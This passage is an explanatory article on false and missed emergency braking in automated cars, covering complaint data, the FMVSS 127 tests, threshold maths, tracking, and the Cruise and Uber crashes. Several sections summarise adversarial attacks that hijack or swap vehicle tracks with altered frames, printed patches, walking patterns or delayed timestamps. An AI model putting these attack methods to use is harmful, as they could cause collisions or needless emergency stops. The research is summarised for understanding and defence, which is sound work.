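Hard emergency braking may well cause crashes that a moderate slowdown doesn't, but comparing the Tesla and Honda rows doesn't establish this, because a driver who has just crashed has more reason to complain than one who briefly slowed by 10 mph. For the same reason, the 31 alleged crashes among 1,294 Honda complaints don't mean that 2.4% of false activations end in a crash. Calculating that rate requires the total number of false activations, including unreported ones, and a rate per kilometre also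 requires the distance driven.

Publicity also changes the counts. Tesla complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that the regulator does not verify owners' complaints. Even the starting count is uncertain. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) gives 354 complaints when the investigation opened, but the closing document gives 314 for the same day.

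The biggest gap in these records, for the question of brief detections, is that most of the cases have no established cause. A complaint contains the driver's account of an empty lane but no sensor frames, so nobody can tell from it whether the car braked for a reflection that lasted two frames or for something that stayed in view for seconds. The records also give no basis for calling any of the cases an attack.

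The drivers' descriptions suggest that a longer confirmation rule would not have prevented some of the braking. Many Tesla drivers reported sunny roads with shadows across them, and truckers blamed shadows from overpasses and from guardrails on curves. An analysis by *The Washington Post*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that about a third of the sudden slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways in situations such as a truck approaching in the distance. A shadow can stay in view for many frames, and an approaching truck is a real object. If the car braked because it misjudged the truck's path, more detections would only have raised its confidence that the truck existed.

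### The false-activation tests in FMVSS 127

The US standard for automatic emergency braking in light vehicles, FMVSS 127, limits both kinds of error. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in its current eCFR text, requires a car to avoid hitting other vehicles and pedestrian mannequins in a series of tests. In false-activation tests, where there is nothing to brake for, the car must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration that manual braking would produce.

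The Department of Transportation named two such tests in its 2023 proposal for the standard, the steel trench plate and the pass-through. In the first, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind road crews use to cover holes, measuring 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. In the second, two vehicles stand outside the car's path, according to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from the test equipment company 4activeSystems.

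The plate and the two vehicles are real objects that stay in place throughout the approach, so neither test involves a brief detection, and a confirmation rule would accept all three objects. To pass, the car has to determine that it can drive over the plate and between the vehicles. The standard also excludes testing in rain, fog or smoke, under bridges and overhead signs, or towards a low sun. A car could therefore meet the standard and still brake for a cloud of spray or the shadow of an overpass.

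The 0.25 g limit permits moderate false braking even in the tests. A car that loses 10 mph over three seconds, at the mild end of the Tesla reports, decelerates at about 0.15 g on average, which would be within the limit. Losing 20 mph in the same time averages 0.3 g and would exceed it. The standard also makes false activations harder for drivers to avoid, because it generally forbids manufacturers from fitting a control that turns the system off.

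Regulators have changed the standard's details and may soon change its deadline. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test with a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction, and clarified the requirements for driver warnings. A 2025 NHTSA document with the same title then delayed the amendments' effective date. Car makers have challenged the standard in court. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the case was on hold while the government prepared a new proposal.

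A proposal announced on 24 November 2026 would move the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that headline, the extension is not yet final, and the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the *Federal Register*. In preliminary tests, 2025 cars struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light, which is a problem of braking too late or too little. But NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. It has thousands of complaints but still needs better evidence of the harm false activations cause.

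### Missed and false braking as one trade-off

*Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) explains phantom braking with signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out faint signals from noise. The car brakes when the evidence for a hazard from its sensors passes a threshold. That evidence is usually stronger when the hazard is real, but a plastic bag sometimes produces more of it than a pedestrian does. If engineers lower the threshold, the car brakes for more pedestrians but also for more plastic bags.

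A number called d′ measures how well the sensors separate the two cases:

d′ = Z(correct brake rate) − Z(phantom brake rate),

where Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In a made-up example, Berge and colleagues give a car a d′ of 1.65. With a low threshold, it misses 1% of real hazards and brakes for nothing in 75% of harmless cases. With a high one, it brakes for nothing in only 1% of harmless cases but misses 75% of the hazards. The sensors are equally good in both cars. Berge and colleagues call the car that brakes readily "conservative" and the other "liberal", although in signal detection theory a liberal threshold is normally the low one.

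They think manufacturers probably prefer the low threshold, for safety and liability reasons. Their evidence is indirect. Automated shuttles have braked when cyclists overtook them, and on one route, staff had to cut the tall grass beside the road because it kept triggering emergency stops. Automated cars are also often hit from behind and seldom hit pedestrians. A low threshold would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes.

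Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. More frames can reduce both, because they increase d′. If the errors in successive frames are independent and the frames are equally informative, d′ grows with the square root of the number of frames, so four frames double it to 3.3. A car that misses 1% of hazards would then brake for nothing in about 17% of harmless cases instead of 75%. With nine frames, the rate falls to 0.4%. At ten frames a second, waiting for the extra frames delays the decision by 0.3 seconds with four frames and 0.8 seconds with nine. As with counting hits, most of the gain disappears if the errors repeat from frame to frame.

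### How sure a car should be before it brakes

The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the object is real and in the way, Cf the cost of braking for nothing, and Cm the cost of failing to brake for a real object. If the car brakes, its expected loss is (1 − p)Cf. If it doesn't, the expected loss is pCm. Braking is better when pCm is larger than (1 − p)Cf, which means when

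p > Cf / (Cf + Cm).

If missing a real object is 100 times as bad as stopping for a false one, the car should brake whenever the probability that the object is real exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, even if the object is almost certainly not there.

A 1% threshold is less extreme than it sounds, because p takes the prior probability into account and is not the detector's confidence score. With the earlier prior of 1 in 10,000, one detection raises p to 0.9%, just below the threshold, and a second raises it to 45%. So the car should ignore the first detection in this case and brake on the second.

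A threshold of 1% could still produce a lot of false braking. If every object the car braked for had a p of exactly 1%, it would brake for 99 phantoms for each real person. Braking is still the right choice under the formula, because 99 false stops together count as less harm than one miss. Passengers and following drivers might disagree, and if false braking leads people to stop using the system, Cf should include that loss too.

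Cf depends on how hard and how long the car brakes, and on how closely another vehicle follows. Suppose the car brakes from 13.4 m/s to a standstill, and a driver following at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes equally hard. That driver needs a gap of at least 20 metres to avoid a crash. If the car instead releases the brakes after 0.3 seconds, when the phantom object disappears, it loses only 2.1 m/s, and the gap shrinks by about 3 metres before the driver behind responds. With nobody behind, a false stop may cause only a jolt and a few seconds' delay. Gentler braking also lowers Cf, which is the reason to brake partially before the car is sure the object is real.

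Cyclists have less protection than drivers when the vehicle in front stops. In a simulator, Berge and colleagues had a cyclist ride 14 to 21 metres behind an automated car at nearly 30 km/h. The cyclist stopped every time the car did, starting to slow 1.0 to 1.6 seconds after the car did, and rode on whenever the car failed to brake for a pedestrian. The only participant was one of the researchers, so the trial can illustrate the risk but not how large it is.

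### When another frame is worth the wait

The formula above compares braking now with never braking, but a car can usually wait for one more frame and then decide. The relevant quantity is then H, the extra harm from braking one frame late, which may be far smaller than Cm.

Let q be the probability that a false detection disappears in the next frame, and assume that a real object will still be there. If the car waits and then brakes only for a detection that repeats, it loses H if the object is real, but avoids a false stop with probability q if it isn't. Waiting is better when pH is less than (1 − p)qCf, or when

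p < qCf / (qCf + H).

At 80 metres and 13.4 m/s, the car can stop with plenty of room whichever frame it acts on, so H is practically zero and it should wait. At 15 metres, each frame of delay adds about a tenth of the full-speed impact energy. If we roughly assume that harm is proportional to impact energy and that a full-speed impact is 100 times as harmful as a false stop, H is about 10 times Cf. If false detections are independent and repeat only 1% of the time, q is 0.99 and the car should wait only while p is below about 9%. With the 1-in-10,000 prior, it again waits after the first detection and brakes after the second.

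The location can change that answer. If the car is passing a school at closing time and the prior is 1 in 500, the first detection raises p to 15%, and the car should brake at once. Traffic behind the car can change it too. On an empty road, a false stop might do only a twentieth of the harm assumed earlier. The limit for waiting then falls to about 0.5%, so the car should brake on the first detection even with the lower prior. If a lorry is close behind and a false stop does ten times the harm assumed earlier, the limit rises to 49%, slightly above the 45% reached after two detections, and the car should wait for a third.

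Allowing for missed detections makes waiting less attractive. If the detector may lose a real pedestrian in the next frame, the car risks a delay of two or more frames, and H has to include that risk.

Waiting also helps less when a false detection is likely to persist. The earlier reflection has a 0.8 probability of staying for the next frame, so q is only 0.2, and the limit for waiting at 15 metres falls from 9% to about 2%.

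## Why speed and path estimates need an unbroken track

With the detection rates used earlier, two sweeps can be enough to confirm that the child between the vans is real. But whether she will be in the car's way depends on her speed and direction, which take longer to measure. The tracker can measure them only if it links her detections into one track.

### How the speed error shrinks

A tracker can estimate an object's speed by fitting a straight line to its positions over time. If it has N positions, Δt seconds apart, and each has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variance of the fitted speed is

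12σ² / (Δt² × N(N² − 1)).

The formula comes from the standard rule for a fitted line, in which the variance of the slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the measurement times from their average. For equally spaced frames, that sum is Δt²N(N² − 1)/12. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and it shrinks quickly because each new frame adds a measurement and also lengthens the time over which the tracker observes the movement.

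The table gives the errors for the child between the vans, assuming σ is 10 centimetres and the sensor makes ten sweeps a second. The last column is the error in her predicted sideways position when the car, travelling at a steady 50 km/h, reaches her.

| Sweeps | Time since the first | Error in speed | Error in predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.41 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.71 m/s | 1.2 m |
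| 5 | 0.4 s | 0.32 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 0.11 m/s | 0.15 m |

A pedestrian walks at about 1.4 m/s. After two sweeps, the error in the speed estimate is as large as that, so the tracker can't determine whether the child is crossing, standing still or stepping back. By the fifth sweep, the estimate is accurate enough to distinguish them. On a dry road, this car can wait 0.6 seconds after the first sweep and still stop in time, which is enough for five sweeps but not ten.

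These figures are optimistic for a child who has just come into view. The formula assumes a constant speed, and a fit to ten sweeps will underestimate her speed if she stood still for the first five and then ran. The errors may not be independent either. If the detector draws its box around only the visible part of her as she emerges from behind the van, one side of the box moves at her speed while the other stays at the van's edge, so the centre moves at half her speed.

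Most trackers use a Kalman filter instead of refitting a line in every frame. The filter predicts the object's next position from its estimated speed, compares the prediction with the new box, and corrects both position and speed by a share of the difference. A larger share lets the tracker respond sooner when the child starts to run, but it also makes the estimate noisier.

If the track breaks after the tenth sweep, the new track starts with one position and no speed. On the next sweep the speed error is 1.41 m/s again, and the tracker needs eight more sweeps to bring it back to 0.11 m/s. The car travels 12.5 metres in those 0.9 seconds. A break therefore harms the speed estimate more than the evidence that she exists, which two or three detections can restore.

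### What radar adds

A radar can measure speed from a single frame, because an object's movement towards or away from it shifts the frequency of the returning wave. If a car ahead brakes hard, the radar measures the closing speed at once, and a new track can start with that speed.

But the radar measures only how fast an object moves toward or away from it. If the child is 25 metres ahead and 1 metre to one side, only about 0.06 m/s of her 1.5 m/s is in that direction, so the car still has to work out her crossing speed from successive positions. Radar therefore helps most with vehicles ahead and oncoming traffic, and least with a pedestrian who walks straight across the road.

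### What a label change does

Suppose the child has a scooter, and the detector labels her "pedestrian" for ten sweeps and "bicycle" in the eleventh. Her movement hasn't changed, but the new label can affect the software in three places.

A changed label can first affect how the tracker matches boxes to tracks. Many trackers compare a box only with tracks of the same class, so that a pedestrian's box can't join the track of a car she is walking past. This also keeps the "bicycle" box from joining the child's track. The tracker records a miss, coasts the old track at its last speed, and starts a tentative bicycle track with no history. If the tracker requires three hits in a row, it confirms the new track on the thirteenth sweep at the earliest, and it may never do so if the label alternates. Until then, the planner receives only the coasting track, which still shows the child walking even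 if she has stopped.

Even if the tracker matches across classes, the label can change the motion model. A pedestrian model usually allows movement in any direction, while a bicycle model usually assumes the bicycle moves in the direction it points. If the detector draws a bicycle box that points along the road, the filter may treat the child's sideways movement as noise and underestimate how fast she is crossing.

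The prediction stage may also use the label to choose a goal for the object. It might predict that a pedestrian will cross to the opposite pavement and that a cyclist will follow the lane. If the child's label changes from pedestrian to cyclist, her forecast switches from a path that leaves the lane in about two seconds to one that stays in it, although her recorded positions are the same. An object with an unknown label may get no goal, and the software may then assume that it will stay where it is.

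Repeated label changes are worse. If the label changes every three sweeps and the tracker starts again each time, the speed error never falls below 0.71 m/s. In the fatal Arizona crash, Uber's test car also discarded an object's history each time its label changed.

### How to keep the history

The tracker can avoid most of this by treating the label as uncertain. Instead of adopting the latest label, it keeps a probability for each class and updates it with every frame:

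P(class | labels) ∝ P(class) × P(label 1 | class) × … × P(label n | class).

Suppose a box contains either a pedestrian or a bicycle, with equal chances at the start, and the detector picks the right label in 80% of frames. Each "pedestrian" label multiplies the odds in favour of a pedestrian by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After ten such labels, the odds are about a million to one. A "bicycle" label in the next frame only reduces them to about 260,000 to one.

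Those odds are too high because labels, like hits, aren't independent from frame to frame. If the ten labels contain only as much information as three independent ones, the odds are 64 to one. A contrary label reduces them to 16 to one, or a probability of 94%, so the tracker still classifies the child as a pedestrian.

The tracker also has to be able to change an object's label, since the first ten labels may have been wrong. At odds of a million to one, it would need more than ten contrary labels to switch. An engineer can reduce that number by capping the probability at, say, 99%. One contrary label then lowers it to 96%, and the fourth in a row makes "bicycle" more likely. The tracker could also give more weight to labels from closer range, where the detector has more points.

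The matching rule also needs to change, because a tracker with a stable class probability will still break the track if the rule excludes a detection whose label differs from the track's. Class-agnostic association ignores the label and matches boxes by position, size or appearance. This makes it more likely that a pedestrian's box will join the track of a bicycle leaning beside her. A compromise is to penalise mismatched labels, with a small penalty between a pedestrian and a bicycle and a large one between a pedestrian and a lorry.

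If the class changes, the tracker can keep the recorded positions, since they don't depend on the label, and run them through the new motion model. With all ten positions, the speed error stays near 0.11 m/s instead of returning to 1.41 m/s. The prediction stage can also forecast a path for each likely class, so the planner can allow for both a child who crosses and one who rides along the lane.

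### Attacks that move a track

An attacker who knows how a tracker links boxes between frames can use those links to create false movement. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such attack, called tracker hijacking. The paper starts from the problem that hiding a car from the detector achieves little, because the tracker keeps predicting the car's position for a while after detections stop. If the tracker keeps a lost track for 60 frames, which is two seconds at 30 frames a second, an attacker would have to hide the car in all 60.

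The hijacking attack instead alters the image so that the detector misses the car's true box and reports a similar one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track, and the Kalman filter calculates a false sideways speed. At 30 frames a second, a jump of 30 centimetres between frames implies a sideways speed of 9 m/s, although the filter adopts only part of that speed. When the attack stops, the detector finds the real car again, but the track has moved too far away to match.

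The false track can then persist for 60 frames, or two seconds. The real car gets a new track only after six detections, which take 0.2 seconds. The tracker's safeguards therefore prolong the attacker's error after the images return to normal.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 dashcam clips hand-picked from 100 random ones. In half, they tried to make a parked car appear to move into the road, and in the other half, to make a car ahead appear to move out of the way. They counted an attempt as successful if the car's true box no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended. The attack needed two to three altered frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. A single altered frame worked in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on the filter's setting for how noisy detections are.

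Jia and colleagues ran a purely digital test, editing recorded video with full knowledge of the detector. Their measure of success doesn't require a crash or even a braking error. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres while a track is missing for 0.2 seconds, which matters only if the car ahead is close or braking.

The older attack's near-perfect success rate also fell sharply in a later comparison. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it against Apollo's tracker with four detectors. It succeeded 24.8% of the time on three of them and 8.3% on the fourth. It tended either to make the box disappear or to leave it almost unchanged, because the attacker has to erase one box and create another at the same time.

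Their own version first searches for the best place on the car for a printed patch, then alternates between making the false box appear and moving it to the right place. On 40 clips from two driving datasets, with four detectors and four trackers, it succeeded 98.1% of the time by the same definition, and successful attempts took an average of 2.8 frames. The attacker needs to know the detector in detail but not the tracker.

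Ma and colleagues also fixed a printed patch, 74 centimetres square, to the back of a real car and filmed it inside a car park and on its roof. Apollo's detector and tracker processed the 40 videos, and the attack succeeded in 77.5% of them. It worked better in daylight on the roof (85%) than in the dimmer light inside (70%). Without the patch, the software made no such errors. In separate simulations with the full Apollo system, 81.3% of attempts on average led to a collision or a needless emergency stop. The tests with a real car covered only tracking, so the evidence that the attack harms driving comes from simulation.

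A person can confuse a tracker without altering the image. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025), an attacker walks close to another pedestrian and then suddenly stops or speeds up. The Kalman filter predicts steady movement, so it places the attacker near the other person's actual position and the other person near the attacker's. The tracker chooses the set of matches with the smallest total mismatch, which is now the wrong one, and swaps their identities. The car could then use the history of someone walking into the road to forecast the path of someone walking along the pavement.

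In simulation, with perfect bounding boxes and a computer steering the attacker, the attack swapped identities in every run against SORT and in 45% to 93% of runs against five other trackers. People succeeded much less often in tests in an empty car park, with a camera on the bonnet of a Toyota Prius. When they crossed in front of the car, they transferred an identity in SORT in 37.5% of attempts. Their highest success rate for any tracker and scenario was 45%.

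The results without an attack may matter more for ordinary driving. When two people crossed paths in front of the car, SORT mixed up their identities 16% of the time, even though no label had changed. StrongSORT, a tracker that also compares appearance and adjusts the filter to the detector's confidence, made no such mistakes in the real trials without an attack. But under attack, it did much worse in simulation, where the two walkers looked identical.

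These trackers all work on flat camera images, in which two people can overlap while standing metres apart. Wang and colleagues suggest adding depth from LiDAR or several cameras, which would separate many of these pairs. Depth would help less when the two people are shoulder to shoulder.

### When the sensors disagree about the time

Speed estimates depend on accurate times as well as accurate positions. When the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a 20-millisecond timestamp error misplaces a stationary object by 28 centimetres, nearly three times the position error assumed in the table. Software that combines a camera and a LiDAR also uses timestamps to match each image to a sweep, so a timestamp error can cause a mismatch.

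In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if an attacker corrupts this timing but leaves the images and laser points untouched. They tested one tracker, which combines camera and laser data, on KITTI recordings. A delay of three camera frames (0.3 seconds) cut its accuracy for cars by 73%, and identity switches rose sharply as the delay grew.

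Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced accuracy by only 1.4%, while random delays of up to five frames in each sensor reduced it by 60.5%. The tracker apparently depends much more on the two streams being synchronized and frames arriving in order than on the data being recent. A constant delay can still be dangerous even if the tracks stay intact, because a car travelling at 50 km/h with data half a second old would have about 7 metres less in which to brake.

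The 73% figure comes from one tracker, and other parts of the software respond differently. In a detector that also uses both sensors, the camera delay made almost no difference, but one frame of LiDAR delay cut average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. In simulations with Autoware, old LiDAR sweeps with new timestamps made the car miss an oncoming truck in one case and brake for a vehicle that had already passed in another. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, and Shahriar and colleagues did not test the attack on a real car.

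They also trained a detector to spot the attack by checking whether recent camera and LiDAR frames resemble each other in the usual way. It recognised constant delays more reliably than random ones, which can look like ordinary timing jitter. Signed timestamps would address the problem before the software pairs the frames.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A track can also fail when an object suddenly moves in a way the software did not predict. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, and its redacted report is part of Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024).

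The Cruise car detected, classified and tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second of the first impact, classification and tracking became intermittent. The car last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. Its software then treated her as an unknown object that it could not track accurately, but it also detected occupied space ahead and sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before contact. The car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph (about 30 km/h) before it hit her.

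To avoid her completely, the car would have had to command the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian a few feet away, and that an immediate response could have prevented the collision. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. It blamed the Nissan's impact for throwing her into the lane, and named the car's failure to anticipate this, but not the intermittent tracking, as a contributing factor.

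Both readings are compatible with the 0.78 seconds, which leaves no time to react after she landed. To brake by the time she landed, the car would have had to predict her path earlier. She separated from the Nissan 1.17 seconds before contact, so the car had about 0.4 seconds, or four frames at ten a second, to measure her new movement. With the 10-centimetre error used above, four frames give a speed error of 0.45 m/s, and the error for a tumbling body is probably larger. Her long earlier track would not have helped here, because her speed before the impact had little to do with her speed after it. An unbroken track could still have kept a record that a person was there.

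There is stronger evidence that the inaccurate track affected what the car did next. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. Its collision software used the latest track to work out where the impact had occurred. Because that track was inaccurate, the software registered a side impact and made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mislabelled lane edge in the map also contributed, since the car was already in the outermost lane.

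Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of this second movement. After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so losing the label didn't affect the car's response, but having the wrong position did. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023, according to NHTSA.

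## The 2018 Tempe crash: changing labels and lost tracking history

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide avenue. The car had detected her for several seconds but still forecast her path as if she had only just appeared. It was a modified Volvo XC90, driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s) with one human operator behind the wheel. The road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB obtained the car's record of each label and forecast, so its report shows how the software labeled her and forecast her path from first detection to impact.

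### What the car recorded

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and 3 metres out from the median. The LiDAR detected her 0.4 seconds later and supplied all the later labels. The software labelled unknown objects "other".

| Time before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stays where it is |
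| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Follows the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and following the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Follows the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Follows the car's own lane |

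For the first four seconds, no forecast put her in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer to the right of her as if she were a stationary object. But she was walking to the right, and by 1.2 seconds before impact the plan no longer worked. The software registered an emergency only then.

Even at that point, the system had not detected that she was crossing. It predicted that bicycles would follow whatever lane they were in, so it forecast her path in front of the car only because she was now in the car's lane. The car had slowed slightly for a right turn at the next junction but had not braked for her, and it hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

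### How a new label erased her movement

To predict an object's path, Uber's software combined its past positions with a goal based on its class, which for a vehicle or bicycle was usually to follow its lane. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It then had Herzberg's current position but no measured speed for her, and it usually forecast that she would stay where she was. If the new class lasted, the software could use the positions it had collected since the change.

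The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. That works for a box lying in the next lane but fails for a person walking from that lane into the car's path.

At ten sweeps a second, the LiDAR would have scanned the pedestrian about 50 times before the crash, and a rule requiring three detections in a row could have confirmed her at a distance of nearly 100 metres. The NTSB found that the system kept tracking her until the crash. Her tracking history was missing only when the software made a new forecast of her path, so a looser confirmation rule would not have helped.

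The car could have used the discarded positions to forecast the collision with about 80 metres left to brake. Judging by the lane widths, the pedestrian walked roughly 9 metres across the road in 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres a second. If the software had kept her first ten LiDAR positions, each with an independent error of 10 centimetres, a straight line through them would have predicted her sideways position at impact to within about half a metre, more than four seconds ahead. Position errors are probably larger at that range, but even errors three times as large would give an uncertainty of 1.6 metres, in a lane 4.1 metres wide.

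The resets explain only part of the failure. The LiDAR's first label, "other", lasted a full second, during which the software could not predict a crossing because it assumed that unknown objects stay still. The "bicycle" label later lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. This gave the software about a second of unbroken history of her walking across the road, yet it still predicted that she would follow the left lane. The NTSB doesn't explain why. Most likely, the software gave more weight to her assumed goal than to her measured movement. If so, keeping the history would not have been enough unless the software also relied less on the goal.

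The software never labelled her a pedestrian, the only label that might have led to the right forecast. It did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could forecast a crossing from their measured speed if it labelled them as pedestrians continuously. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* (2019) reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB report is less clear. One passage links the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, while the analysis says that the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking.

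Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to rehearse this. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. Uber's software, however, did not assign jaywalkers the goal of crossing the road.

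### The one-second hold on emergency braking

When the software registered the emergency, it did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit). During this delay, called action suppression, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

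The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the hold began. It slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during the hold, an average of 18.7 metres a second, so it covered about 19 metres and had less than 4 metres left.

The rule for what the car did after the one-second hold made the delay more harmful. The car would brake if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The hold began only when the required braking was already beyond the limits, and driving towards an obstacle for another second increases the braking required. Stopping short of Herzberg would have taken a steady 8.4 m/s² at the start of the hold and about 46 m/s² at the end, five times what the tyres could deliver. The car could therefore brake hard after the hold only if the hazard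 had moved or the software had misjudged it.

According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which summarises the investigators' first findings, Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control, to avoid erratic behaviour. The final report describes a narrower restriction, under which the car could brake at up to 7 m/s² if that would prevent a crash.

A rough calculation shows how much the hold and the braking limits each mattered. It assumes that the car responds as soon as the software registers the emergency, that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, and that Herzberg is still in the way when the car arrives. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road.

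| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| One-second hold, as happened | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits at the time | 34 mph (55 km/h) |
| Immediate braking with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 27 mph (43 km/h) |
| Immediate braking as hard as the road allowed | 13 mph (21 km/h) |

Removing only the hold would have cut the impact speed by about 5 mph. With deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left before impact. With the strongest braking, the car would also have reached her about half a second later, when she would have walked another 0.8 metres and might have been nearly out of its path.

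Tests of Volvo's own emergency braking suggest the same. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk, and in each its standard system started braking 1.4 seconds before the time of the actual impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software registered the emergency. The car missed her in 17 simulations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of its path, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

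Uber had set the Volvo system to switch off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brake module also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Action suppression was a temporal consistency check, like a confirmation rule, but Uber applied it at the last step, where a delay does the most harm. If the software had instead waited one second after the first LiDAR detection before accepting Herzberg as real, the car would still have been about 80 metres from her.

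The car's sensors had first detected her 4.4 seconds before the hold began, so there was little reason to suspect a momentary false detection. But the one-second timer started when the software first forecast an unavoidable collision, regardless of how long the car had been detecting her. A timer that took this history into account could have skipped the wait. It would still need some protection against bad forecasts for real objects, such as a mistaken prediction that a parked car will pull out.

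Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended its test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these collisions followed needless braking. The agency accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining that delay with a design that didn't brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, because the combination left the human operator as the main protection.

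### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the driving time, including five of the last six seconds, and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

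An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking at any time in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached Herzberg. The NTSB therefore estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

However, the one-second hold was a poor way to hand control to a human. The car gave no alert when the hold began and sounded one only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert at the start would have left only 1.2 seconds, and an attentive driver typically needs about 1.5 seconds to respond, so the design could work only if the operator had already seen the danger.

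Uber had also weakened that protection. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, to run more cars, and gave the remaining operator a tablet for recording unusual events. Cameras faced the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018. The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB attributed her distraction partly to automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

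The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

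The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the changing labels, but the agency found that Uber had failed to manage the risk from software that could not classify the pedestrian or predict her path. The NTSB expects software under development to make such errors, and says the danger depends on what other safeguards are in place. On that view, the car did not brake early because of the label fault, and nothing else stopped it because the Volvo system was disabled and the operator was distracted.

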